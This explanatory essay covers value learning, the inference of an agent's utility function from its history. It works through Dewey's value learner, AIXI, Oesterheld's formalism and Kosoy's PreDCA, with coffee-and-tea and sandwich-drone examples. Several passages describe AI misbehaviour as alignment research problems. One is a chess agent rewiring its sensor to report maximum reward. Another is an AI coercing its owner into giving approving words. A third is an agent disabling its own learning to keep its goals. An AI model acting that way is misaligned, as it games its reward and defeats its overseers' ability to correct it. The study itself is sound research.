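# Learning an agent's utility function from its past observations and choices

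## What it means to infer a utility function from past behaviour

Value learning is a family of proposals for having an AI system infer its goals from evidence instead of having designers program them in. In the proposals discussed here, the evidence is behaviour, in the form of a record of what some agent, usually a person, has observed and chosen. From that record the system, or learner, infers a utility function, a numerical description of what the agent prefers. LessWrong's *value learning*, a reference entry on an online forum about rationality and AI, credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 described an agent that weighs many possible utility functions by their probability. The ideas behind it are older and come mostly from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to maximise a numerical score.

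### The basic terms

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walk has a utility of 10 if the agent stays dry with both hands free, 5 if the agent stays dry but has to carry an umbrella, and 0 if the agent gets wet. An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by each outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. If the chance of rain is 60 per cent, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so according to expected utility theory, the agent should take the umbrella.

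The ranking of the outcomes is not enough to determine that answer. Changing the three numbers to 8, 4 and 2 preserves the order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. This is because carrying the umbrella sits halfway between the worst outcome and the best in the original numbers, but only a third of the way up in the new ones. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes a recommendation. So a learner has to recover the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes, but not the absolute numbers. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) make the related point that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preference it stands for.

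Utility here measures preference. Bentham and Mill used the word to mean pleasure or happiness, and the philosopher John Broome uses it for what is objectively better. A person's choices are at best indirect evidence about utility in either of those senses.

A history is the sequence of an agent's observations and actions up to some time, such as seeing clouds, taking an umbrella, seeing rain and opening the umbrella. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in every situation, such as "take the umbrella whenever the sky is grey". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) allows for chance by defining a policy as a rule that gives each available action a probability, given the history and a new observation. The difference between a history and a policy matters for value learning because a history contains only the situations that came up, so anyone who wants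 to infer the policy from it has to guess what the agent would do in the others.

A reward function gives each step a score, such as minus one for every minute in the rain, and the scores are added up over time. Bowling and colleagues work out when a utility function over whole histories can take this form. It always can if the reward for each step equals the change in utility that the step brings, but calculating that reward may require a memory of everything that has happened so far. For the reward to depend on the latest step alone, the agent's preferences must satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth. Under the fifth axiom, roughly, putting the same first step in front of two different futures may shrink the gap between them by some factor but may not reverse it. Somebody who generally prefers coffee, but prefers tea straight after a coffee, breaks this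 axiom unless the reward function's input includes the previous cup.

The last term is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when evidence comes in. The revised probability (the posterior) equals the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence (the prior), multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true (the likelihood), and divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example using American mortality figures. About 0.9 per cent of Americans alive at the start of 2000 died that year, and 57 per cent of those who died were 75 or older. People of that age made up 6 per cent of the population, so learning that a randomly chosen American was at least 75 raises the probability that he or she died that year from about 0.9 to 8.2 per cent.

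According to the same entry, people who start from different priors can often agree on the likelihood, because an experiment can settle it. For example, a hospital can count how often a test comes out positive in patients who have the disease. No comparable group of people exists whose utility functions are already known, so the probability of a choice given a utility function has to come from a theory of how people choose.

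### Why not write the values down?

People have tried to specify a machine's goal directly, at least on paper, with bad results. Soares (2015) reviews several attempts in *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2001, Bill Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise positive emotion in faces, voices and body language, then building a powerful machine that acts to bring about as much of it as possible. Soares argues that a world full of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser would score highest. The goal rewards the number of happy-looking objects but leaves out their size and moral worth, and a strong optimiser will push whatever a goal leaves out to any extreme that helps. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw. Added restrictions don't help much. If the designers insist on real humans, the machine can drug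 them, and if they forbid drugs, it can stimulate the brain's pleasure centres directly.

This is speculation about machines far stronger than any that existed in 2015, but Soares also gives a small real example. Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by trial and selection, to develop an oscillating circuit. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines. Nobody had thought of radio reception as part of the problem. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a more routine version of this problem. A designer writes a simple stand-in for the real goal, sees the agent find an easy way to score well on it, adds a requirement, and repeats the process.

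Soares bases his alternative on an analogy with recognising cats in videos. Nobody can write a formal test by hand for whether a video contains a cat, but programmers can train a system to recognise cats, and perhaps a system could learn values in the same indirect way. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues similarly in *What is ambitious value learning?* that small errors in a hand-written goal can do great damage, and that machine learning is good at finding the right hypothesis in a vast space.

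A reader of Shah's post objected that "learn it from the data" is not a simple instruction either. Somebody still has to specify which thing in the data is the human, what to do when the human is inconsistent, and how actions or brain states relate to goals, and they can get these wrong just as they can when writing down values by hand. Shah largely agreed. The objection seems right. Value learning still requires people to write something by hand, but they describe the link between values and behaviour instead of the values themselves. The case for value learning therefore depends on that link being much shorter to write down than the values are.

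### Adopting a utility function and inferring someone else's

"Learning a utility function from past observations" can describe two different jobs, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

In one sense, inferring a utility function means that the learner uses its own history to decide what it should itself maximise. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) describes value learners that do this. They can take on any initially unknown utility function, provided that the designers supply "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. The blog post *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's agent with a drone that is bringing you a sandwich. The right utility function for the drone depends on whether you are at home or at work, and the drone should update its utility function once it learns which. It could learn this from your phone's signal, without observing anyone's choices.

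The other job is to infer what another agent values from its past choices. The result is a belief about the world, like a belief about somebody's height, and the learner need not care about those values. Soares points out that people have understood for some time that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they have not concluded that contraceptives are abhorrent. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies this kind of inference, represents an agent's value system as a ranking that combines several values according to how much each matters to that agent. For travellers, one such value is efficiency, and a trip's efficiency score could be the negative of its duration.

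When one agent watches another, each has its own history of observations and actions. The person's history might be that they saw both jars and took the coffee, while the learner's is that it pointed the camera at the kitchen and saw a person take the coffee. For this reason, Bowling and colleagues treat separately the case where the preferences belong to someone other than the acting agent. In their set-up, the person who holds the preferences has their own observation stream, which may contain more than the agent ever sees.

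Armstrong and colleagues connect the two jobs mathematically. They define a learning process as the probabilities P(R | h) of each candidate R given each complete history h of the learner. (They call R a reward function, but it scores whole histories, so it is a utility function in the terms above.) The definition doesn't require R to reflect any fact outside the learner. Their example is a child who decides between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor by asking one parent. If the parents always agree, the child can ask either of them and find out something that was already true. But if the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that this is not really learning.

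When there is a fact to find out, the process breaks into two factors:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), with the sum running over the possible environments μ.

The learner uses ordinary Bayesian inference to compute P(μ | h), the probability that the world is μ given its history h. The designers fix P(R | μ) in advance as a rule for which utility function R is the right one in each world. Suppose the possible worlds differ in what a particular person values. The learner observes the person's choices as part of its history and infers the person's values from them. If the designers' rule is "adopt the utility function that this person has", those inferred values are evidence about what the learner should maximise. Soares sketches much the same design, in which designers mark off the part of the system's world model that represents the operator, write explicit rules for extracting the operator's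 preferences from it, and let those preferences alter how the system rates outcomes.

However many choices a learner observes, its designers must still decide what rule it acts on. Even if it inferred one person's tastes perfectly, the designers could have it serve the whole household instead, or the person's health.

### Copying a person and outdoing them

What the learner needs to infer also depends on how the result will be used. Shah notes that much of the work on inverse reinforcement learning, the family of algorithms that infer reward functions from behaviour, aims to imitate a person, and imitation can at best match that person. Shah uses the term "ambitious value learning" for the harder task of finding an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable system can maximise it and do better for people than they could do for themselves.

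A learner that watches a poor chess player can imitate the player just by predicting the next move, blunders included. To play better on the player's behalf, it has to infer that the player was trying to win and that the blunders were mistakes. The moves aren't labelled with this information, which is why Shah holds that any such learner needs a good model of human mistakes.

One reader proposed getting around this by first learning how people want their lives to go, then learning their full values only from lives that go that way. Shah replied that this proposal also contains a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong in anything they do except when they talk about how they want their lives to go. That assumption may be false, since people say they want freedom from manipulation, but some of them might have been better off if they had let an AI argue with them about what they care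 about.

Shah grants ambitious value learning extremely generous conditions, including unlimited computing power and the ability to place a person in any simulated environment, with false memories of the life that led there, and watch what they do. A reader objected that even then, giving someone a different past may produce a different person with different values. Shah suggested starting from the person as they are now, with their real memories, but conceded that if different experiences do lead to different values, the idea of a true human utility function is in doubt. Shah thinks ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong target. It is still a useful standard, because it shows how much a learner would have to know.

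### Ten days of coffee and tea

A real record contains far less information than Shah's imaginary one. In a very small example, a person chooses between coffee and tea once a day for ten days, choosing tea on days 5 and 10 and coffee on the other eight. The learner sees only these ten choices.

Most people would infer from this that the person prefers coffee and occasionally fancies a tea. They may well be right, but they are relying on what they already know about people and hot drinks. Without that knowledge, even the simplest approach goes wrong. LessWrong's *utility extraction* warns that methods which assume consistent behaviour can extract only trivial utility functions, because real choices are often inconsistent. If we assume that the person always takes the drink with the higher utility, and that each drink's utility depends only on the drink and never changes, we have to conclude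 that the two drinks are exactly tied, which is odd for someone who mostly drinks coffee.

To get from the ten choices to a utility function worth acting on, somebody has to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which utility functions are candidates, and what rule connects the record to their probabilities?
2. Which physical thing is the agent, and which of its movements count as choices? Perhaps someone else made the tea on day 5.
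3. What is the utility function about: the drink, the caffeine, the taste, or the pattern over the whole ten days?
4. How do the person's values lead to choices? The two teas could be slips, random variation or a deliberate change every fifth day.
5. If nobody knows how the person errs, can the learner infer the errors and the values together from the same ten choices?
6. What algorithm computes an answer, and what does it assume along the way?
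7. How many other utility functions fit the record equally well, and would more days of the same kind rule any of them out?
8. What should the learner pour on day 11, given what it still does not know?
9. How much of this can anyone actually do at present, for a person and not just for a toy record?

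## Dewey's value-learning agent and what it leaves blank

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, published in 2011 in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence, compares three rules an agent could use to choose its next action. Under all three, the agent scores every way its future could go, weights the scores by probability, and takes the action with the highest total. The rules differ in where the score comes from: a reward signal, a utility function somebody has written down, or a pool of utility functions that the agent weighs by its evidence.

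### Three rules for choosing an action

The common pattern comes from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an agent that in each cycle acts on its environment and receives an input, sometimes with a reward. Its task is to maximise the sum of its future rewards, a problem Hutter regards as formally solved for an agent that knows the true probabilities of its inputs. AIXI doesn't know these probabilities. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it instead treats every computable environment and reward function as a hypothesis, and assigns exponentially higher starting probabilities to those with shorter descriptions.

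Dewey's reward maximiser is an agent of this kind. Suppose it has reached step k of a life that ends at step m. Let p be its history so far, a an action it is considering, and h a complete history, from step 1 to step m, that begins with p and continues with a. The value of the action is

Σ P(h | p, a) × (rₖ + … + rₘ)

The sum is over all complete histories h. P(h | p, a) is the probability of h given the past p and the action a, and rₖ to rₘ are the rewards the agent receives from now until the end.

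These rewards are part of what the agent observes. Dewey objects that real-world reinforcement learning can only produce agents that aim to maximise their reward, and that these agents will often work against people, who have other goals. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chess-playing agent that gets 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will realise that it can alter its sensor to report the maximum reward whatever happens on the board.

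The observation-utility maximiser is meant to repair this. Its designers give it a fixed utility function U, which assigns a number to each complete history, and the value of an action becomes

Σ P(h | p, a) × U(h)

The agent receives no reward that it could tamper with. It also has no general reason to rewrite U, because it judges the consequences of a rewrite by its current U. It may still gain from faking its own observations, since U depends only on observations and actions. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses that weakness by defining utility on the agent's model of the world.

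If U adds up the rewards in h, the agent is the reward maximiser again. Dewey shows that any agent fits this rule if U is 1 for every history in which each action is the one that agent would have taken, and 0 for every other history. So the rule excludes no behaviour, and how well the agent behaves depends entirely on U. The designers have to write U down in advance, which went badly in Hibbard's proposal to maximise signs of happiness.

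Dewey's value learner relieves them of having to pick one function. They supply a pool of candidates instead, and the value of an action is

Σ P₁(h | p, a) × [ Σ U(h) × P₂(U | h) ]

The outer sum again runs over complete histories, and P₁ is the same forecast as P in the other two rules. The inner sum runs over the candidates U in the pool. P₂(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given everything that happens in h, so the bracket is the expected score of h, averaged over the candidates with these probabilities as weights. The designers no longer need to know which candidate is right, as long as the agent's history will contain evidence about it.

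### The sandwich drone, with numbers

The sandwich drone in *Value learners & wireheading* initially assigns equal probability to your being at home or at work, and can find out which for a small penalty. Suppose the pool holds two utility functions. The home function gives 10 points if the sandwich goes to your home and 0 if it goes to your workplace, and the work function does the reverse. Both subtract 1 point if the drone checks your phone's signal, which always reveals where you are. If the drone doesn't check, it leaves the sandwich at the door and learns nothing.

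| Plan | Possible history | P₁ | Home function | Work function | P₂ of home function | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly home | Sandwich goes to your home | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Fly to work | Sandwich goes to your workplace | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Check first | Signal from home, sandwich goes there | 0.5 | 9 | −1 | 1 | 9 |
| Check first | Signal from work, sandwich goes there | 0.5 | −1 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

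Flying straight to either place is worth 5, and checking first is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 9 = 9, so the drone checks. (A history includes the drone's own later actions, so P₁ has to take into account where the drone will fly once it has read the signal.)

This works only because P₂ depends on the whole history, including the part that hasn't happened yet. A drone that judged the future by its present beliefs would give each function a weight of one half in every row. Both histories that begin with a check would then score 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4. The drone would never give up any utility to find out where you are, though it would deliver the sandwich to the right place if somebody forced it to look.

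The answer also depends on how much the drone should trust the signal. If the signal is right with probability q, the bracket after a check is 9q − (1 − q), or 10q − 1. Checking beats guessing only if q is above 0.6. When q is 0.5, the signal carries no information and the value falls to 4.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 21*, a post from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, objected to the averaging. When children watch an adult, the commenter said, they simply act on the goal they find most likely, whereas an agent that averages over goals would do something for each and commit to none. Suppose the drone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that you are at home, can't check, and could leave the sandwich at a café in between. Flying home is worth an expected 6 points. If both functions give the café 7, leaving the sandwich there is a sensible compromise.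 If both give it 4, the drone flies home. Averaging produces a compromise only when the compromise has the better expected score, so the objection doesn't seem serious, at least if the two functions' scores are comparable.

Each entry in the last column of the table depends only on the history, so the column is a utility function over histories. An observation-utility maximiser given that function will behave exactly as the value learner does. The forum post reaches the same conclusion from Dewey's equations. If utility is already a function of the history, then a rule for changing utility functions in response to the history just gives another utility function. So the value learner can't do anything that Dewey's previous agent couldn't. Its advantage is that designers may find it easier to specify which goals are possible and what would be evidence for each than to fill in the last column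 directly. This might matter a great deal for human values, though it hardly matters for two delivery addresses.

### What the designers still have to supply

Dewey calls the design of the pool of utility functions and their probabilities "crucial and nontrivial", and leaves it to others. Everitt and Hutter make the same point in a table listing what the designer of each kind of agent must specify. A utility agent needs a utility function u, while a value learner needs the probability of every u given the observations, which is hardly easier to specify.

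The pool comes first because P₂ can only distribute probability among the candidates in it. If you are having lunch in the park, a drone whose pool contains only the home and work functions will take your sandwich to one of those two places, however clear the signal from the park is. Another commenter on *Superintelligence 21* asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool that includes an adequate function. Making the pool enormous addresses that worry, but then more depends on P₂. A pool of all possible utility functions contains the exact opposite of every function in it, and each pair cancels out unless P₂ gives the two different probabilities.

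P₁ and P₂ are both probabilities, but an agent can directly check only P₁ against experience, because each new observation either fits its forecast or doesn't. AIXI's preference for short descriptions is a standard proposal for P₁. The same approach doesn't work for values. AIXI also starts out not knowing its reward function, but it observes the rewards. A value learner never receives the number U(h) for the correct U, so it has nothing to check a candidate against until somebody specifies how utility functions relate to observations.

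Two learners can both follow Dewey's rule exactly, see the same ten days of coffee and tea, and still act differently because their designers chose different versions of P₂. Suppose the pool contains a coffee function, which gives a point for every day with coffee, and a pattern function, which gives a point for tea on every fifth day and for coffee on all other days. One designer thinks the two teas were slips and chooses a P₂ that gives the coffee function a probability of 0.9 after this record. Another notices that the teas fell on days 5 and 10 and chooses a P₂ that gives it 0.1. Both learners make coffee on day 11. On day 15, the first learner makes coffee because coffee has an expected utility of 0.9 and tea 0.1, while the second makes tea because its values are reversed.

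Dewey's value-learning agent leaves open what should count as evidence. *Superintelligence 21* discusses an AI whose owner keeps describing its actions as "friendly". A reinforcement learner might care about hearing the word as often as possible. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something hidden that it cares about, so tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less reliable. A commenter replied that saying the word is what makes something a positive example, so torturing the owner until he or she says it is a valid generalisation from the training data.

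Their disagreement is about P₂. The post is right if P₂ discounts words that the AI has extracted by force, and the commenter is right if P₂ takes every "friendly" at face value. Everitt and Hutter prove something close to the commenter's case. In their model, a value learner treats the reward it receives as evidence, and keeps only the candidate utility functions that give the resulting state exactly that reward. Suppose you rate the drone's delivery 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and P₂ discards every function that disagrees with your rating. The remaining functions may differ on other things, but they all give the delivery a 7, so the bracket equals 7. The value of an action is then the expected rating. With this P₂, the value learner scores every action as a reward maximiser would, so Dewey's repairs make no difference.

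Dewey says in a footnote that an agent with a well-behaved distribution can't deliberately raise the probability of a particular candidate utility function, but the designers would have to ensure that the distribution is well-behaved. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, studies when agents have a motive to influence which values they learn.

Everitt and Hutter also describe what the evidence would be when a learner watches a person choose. The person's action takes the place of the reward, and the designers supply the probability that somebody with utility function u would take that action in that state. Bayes' rule combines those probabilities with a prior over the pool to give P₂. This improves on "an idea of what constitutes evidence" because it identifies the kind of information that is missing. But Everitt and Hutter don't give the probabilities themselves, such as how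 often a person who prefers coffee makes tea. Soares, writing four years after Dewey, was still asking what an outcome is and what format a data set for learning values would come in.

The candidate utility functions also need a common scale. Rescaling is harmless when there is only one function, but if the designers multiply only the home function by 100, flying home without checking becomes worth 500 while flying to work is still worth 5. Hibbard's framework prevents this particular problem by keeping all utilities between 0 and 1, but that does not justify treating one candidate's 1 as equal to another's.

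### A search over every future

Even with all of that in place, the sum is hard to compute. If there are two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, there are about a million histories of ten steps and more than a billion billion of thirty. An agent with a camera has far more than two possible observations. If the designers take the forecast P₁ from AIXI, no program can calculate its probabilities exactly. Hutter named computation as one of the two main problems remaining once the goal is formally defined, and *From AGI to ASI* still lists AIXI as uncomputable in 2026.

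Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, believe they are the first to rigorously define AIXI-like agents for a general class of utility functions in place of rewards. Their agent has no last step, which creates a difficulty that Dewey avoids by stopping at step m. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent should press the button at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring U to be continuous, which means roughly that two histories must have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. They prove that a best policy then exists.

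Wyeth and Hutter also run into a question about U. Some hypotheses in AIXI's prior predict the beginning of a history and then stop, and no algorithm can remove them all. One interpretation is that the agent may die at that point, so the designers must specify what an unfinished history is worth. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the gap as ignorance instead, and they examine an agent that assumes the worst about whatever comes next. If a program can approximate U from below, it can also produce better and better lower estimates of the value of this agent's best policy. This is still some way from a practical procedure, because the program can't determine how close its estimates are. The death interpretation doesn't guarantee even these estimates.

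The obvious response is to approximate, for example by looking only N steps ahead, but *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this can go wrong in an agent that can modify itself. Somebody who cares only about the next three years might take out a large loan that falls due just after that. Two years later, they will still be looking three years ahead, so they will start worrying about repayment and enjoy the money less. The plan works better if it also stops the later self from worrying. An agent that looks N steps ahead has the same reason to make its successor look only N − 1 steps ahead, then N − 2, and so on. The post concludes that value learners have attractive properties but are computationally unrealistic and cope badly with approximation.

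### A form and not an algorithm

It would be unfair to criticise Dewey's proposal for the amount of computation it needs. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Shah separates the problem of defining the behaviour we want from an AI system from the problem of computing it, and accepts even completely impractical schemes as answers to the first. AIXI meets that standard because, although nobody can run it, its definition determines what it would do once a few conventions are settled.

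Even with an infinitely fast computer, no one could run Dewey's value learner from the paper alone, because the paper doesn't supply two of its inputs, the pool of utility functions and P₂. Different inputs give different agents, and since an observation-utility maximiser can imitate any agent, so can a value learner with only one function in its pool. The equation therefore specifies the form of a value learner but barely constrains its behaviour. Everitt and Hutter go further and count the proposal among those that "have been speculative or vague". That seems right about P₂ but too harsh about the rest of the proposal, which is exact.

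The form is still useful because it separates beliefs about what will happen, in P₁, from beliefs about what matters, in P₂, so designers can see where their assumptions about values have to go. It also gives the agent a reason to learn, since the agent judges each future by what it would believe by the end of that future. This is why the drone gives something up to check the signal. Everitt and Hutter consider an alternative agent that updates its beliefs about utility but always maximises the average utility under its current beliefs. Such an agent would try to avoid learning, so that its future selves kept pursuing something close to its present goal, and in the extreme case it would remove its own ability to learn.

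To use the form for learning from somebody's choices, the designers have to define P₂(U | h) for the histories the learner will actually have. For the drone, the relevant part of h is one reading from a phone. In the coffee example, h is ten days of video from a kitchen rather than a list of eight coffees and two teas.

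## Deciding which physical thing is the agent and what counts as its choices

An entry such as "day 5, tea" already involves much interpretation. The kitchen camera recorded only a pattern of light from a kettle, two jars, a mug and a hand. To read this as a choice, the learner has to treat one part of the scene as the agent and assume that the agent saw both jars, could have taken either, and moved the hand itself rather than having its elbow nudged. The learner is therefore assuming that the agent has a boundary, through which observations enter and actions leave.

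Most theories of agents take that boundary for granted. In AIXI and in Dewey's equations, the agent and its environment are separate and exchange signals. Kosoy and Appel, in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, object that the physical world has no clear division between them. The same laws govern a hand and the jar it holds, and they don't specify where the person ends. An AIXI-like agent therefore needs "bridge rules" that translate, for example, a quantum wavefunction into the pixel values of its camera. Kosoy and Appel think these rules probably take more bits to write down than the laws of physics. An agent that starts without them finds it about as plausible that it is a clump of dust in outer space as that it is a robot. A learner that watches a person needs the same kind of rules for that person.

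Vanessa Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) describes what such rules would have to settle. A person's inputs could be the light on the retina or the voltages at the surface of the brain, and the outputs could be muscle contractions or something further inside the body. It isn't obvious whether an inner monologue counts as an input or an output. Even if the designers know where they want to draw the line, they still have to convey it to the AI. If they wire the person's muscles to sensors, the AI may learn to care about the sensors.

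In practice, researchers choose by hand what counts as the agent and its choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper, gives the example of a mouse looking for cheese. The researcher first picks one variable as the mouse's decision (which way it moves) and another as its possible target (whether it gets the cheese). The method then measures how well the mouse's movements can be predicted by assuming that it is pursuing the target. Choosing by hand is reasonable for a mouse in a small maze, but two proposals try to avoid it by looking for the goals that would best explain a piece of the world.

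### Oesterheld's patterns of cells

In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Caspar Oesterheld (2018) aims to define preference utilitarianism mathematically. This is the view that we should maximise the total satisfaction of everyone's preferences. Earlier formal versions start with a list of agents and their utility functions. Oesterheld starts with a cellular automaton, a world made of cells that each hold one of a few values and change at every time step according to a fixed rule. Such a world is described only by its cells and their values, so anyone who wants to talk about agents has to define them.

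The basic object is a structure, meaning the values of some finite set of cells at one moment. Utility functions here apply to complete histories of the whole world, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that a function u is the structure's own:

P(u | structure at time i) = P(structure at time i | u) × P(u) / P(structure at time i)

The time matters because, without it, identical structures at different times would have to share a utility function, and none of them could care about its own fate in particular.

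Oesterheld accepts that a physical structure has no true intentions beyond its cells, so the probability on the left-hand side has no hidden fact to describe. We can give it a meaning by treating "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "somebody who wanted to maximise u chose this structure". The second statement describes a process that could have produced the data, which we need to apply Bayes' rule. P(structure | u) is then the probability that a roughly rational chooser would put this structure here in order to maximise u.

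This handles goals that almost any structure would serve. Entropy, roughly the disorder of a system, increases around nearly every object, but nobody concludes that objects want it to. For any given u, the probabilities of all the structures that could occupy the same cells add up to 1, so if most of them serve u equally well, each gets only a tiny probability. The other danger is a goal tailored to one structure, such as "let exactly this structure exist", which that structure serves perfectly. Oesterheld suggests using a simplicity prior for P(u), which makes a goal less probable the longer its description in some programming language.

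Suppose the structure covers ten cells, each on or off, so there are 1,024 possible structures, and the chooser picks at random among the best ones for the goal. One goal takes 2 bits to describe and every structure serves it equally well, so its score is 2⁻² × 1/1,024 = 2⁻¹². The made-to-measure goal takes 12 bits to describe and only the actual structure serves it, so its score is 2⁻¹² × 1 = 2⁻¹², the same as the first goal's. A third goal takes 4 bits to describe, and the actual structure is one of four that serve it best. Its score is 2⁻⁴ × 1/4 = 2⁻⁶, so it is 64 times as probable as either of the others.

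Oesterheld counts every structure as an agent, including every arbitrary collection of cells. The hope is that, for meaningless structures, only constant utility functions will get a high probability. These give every history the same number, so they never affect a decision. A structure's welfare is the average of u(h) over all utility functions, weighted by P(u | structure). This is the bracket in Dewey's equation, with a specific proposal for what the weights depend on. A learner meant to serve one particular person still has to be told which structure is that person. It also needs different evidence from the ten-day record, because Oesterheld's formula uses the structure's complete physical state and the record contains only what the person did.

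Oesterheld presents the three distributions on the right-hand side as parameters and suggests how to choose them. P(u) could be Solomonoff's prior, the standard mathematical version of a simplicity prior, although Oesterheld calls P(u) and P(structure) ultimately subjective. If exactly one utility function can be right for each structure, P(structure) is the sum of P(structure | u)P(u) over all u. P(structure | u) is the hard one to choose because it requires a definition of rational choice, which decision theorists disagree about. Oesterheld's approach therefore makes the problem of specifying Dewey's missing P₂ more manageable but doesn't fully solve it.

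### Kosoy's PreDCA

Kosoy's proposal is more specific about that part. Kosoy first called it PreDCA, short for Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance, then renamed it Physicalist Superimitation and later Computational Superimitation. A superimitator is an AI that infers another agent's goals and pursues them much better than that agent does.

In PreDCA, agents are programs. The AI's hypotheses cover both the physical world and what every program outputs, and the framework in Kosoy and Appel's paper connects the two. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) explains the basic test with a robot. If the robot would move left when program P outputs 0 and right when P outputs 1, then the world depends on P's output, and the AI concludes that the world is running P. The AI can look for a person in the same way, as a program whose outputs affect what happens in the kitchen.

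Soto describes a flaw in the test in *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA*. Suppose one program searches for a proof that some formal system is inconsistent, and a second tries to show that the same system is consistent. If one succeeds, the other must fail. A world that runs only the first program would therefore also look different if the second program's output were different. So the test detects every program whose output the world contains information about, including some that nobody is running. Kosoy knows about this problem. Soto thinks it follows so naturally from the framework that fixing it will take a theoretical breakthrough.

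Once the AI has a candidate program G, it asks how good G is at achieving a given goal U. Let G* be the policy that G carries out, and imagine replacing it with a policy π picked at random, with everything outside G's boundary left as it was. Kosoy's measure of agency is

g(G | U) = −log₂ Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ]

The probability is the share of random policies that do at least as well as G under U. If half of them do, g is 1 bit, and if one in a thousand does, g is about 10 bits. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an earlier version of the idea, which is how improbably high a plan's expected utility is among all possible plans.

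Kosoy combines this with K(U), the Kolmogorov complexity of U, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[ U(π) ≥ U(G*) ]

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the right-hand side gives each goal a weight, and dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. The top of the fraction is a simplicity prior like Oesterheld's. Dividing by the bottom has roughly the same effect as multiplying by P(structure | u), but the factor it contributes isn't strictly a likelihood, because its total over all possible policies varies from goal to goal. A goal gets a high weight if it is short and the agent is unusually good at it. The logarithm of the weight is g(G | U) − K(U), which the AI can also use to measure how much of an agent G is. A table perfectly achieves the goal of being exactly that table, but the goal takes so long to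 describe that the table scores badly.

Soto illustrates the trade-off with Alice, who has a large basket of fruit and vegetables and takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato. The goal "pick an apple, then a pomegranate, then a strawberry, then a tomato" fits her choices perfectly but is long. "Pick red things" fits them equally well and is much shorter.

The formulas compare whole policies, but a record doesn't contain a whole policy. In Kosoy's scheme the program supplies one, since it determines what the person would do in every situation. But infinitely many programs would have produced the same ten drinks. Kosoy has the AI choose the one with the highest g − K, so the AI assumes that in situations nobody has seen, the person would keep pursuing some short goal well.

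### The rule applied to coffee and tea

The ten-day record is small enough to work through. Suppose that a policy is just a list of ten drinks and that all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies are equally likely. The lengths of the goals are made up, and they would be longer in any real programming language.

The goal "likes coffee" gives a point for each coffee, and the person scored 8. One policy scores 10, ten score 9 and forty-five score 8, so 56 policies do at least as well as the person. Only the person's policy achieves the goal "make exactly these ten choices". Describing that goal takes 13 bits if "make exactly these choices" takes 3 bits and each day's drink takes 1 bit.

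| Goal | Length in bits | Policies that do at least as well | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coffee | 3 | 56 of 1,024 | 2.29 |
| Exactly these ten choices, listed day by day | 13 | 1 of 1,024 | 0.125 |
| Exactly these ten choices, described as "tea every fifth day" | 7 | 1 of 1,024 | 8 |

In the first two rows, the rule does what Kosoy wants. The coffee goal outweighs the list goal by about 18 to 1, although the list fits the record perfectly and coffee doesn't. But the teas fell on days 5 and 10, so "tea every fifth day" describes all ten choices in, say, 4 bits. With the 3 bits for "make exactly these choices", this shortens the list goal to 7 bits and raises its weight to 8, which is more than coffee's.

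More data increases the exact-choices goal's lead over "likes coffee" when the choices follow a regular pattern. Each extra day halves the share of policies that achieve the goal, while the description of the pattern stays the same length. If each day's drink took a full bit to describe, the longer description would cancel this gain. After a hundred days with tea every fifth day, the exact-choices goal would be ahead by more than 10¹⁹ to 1.

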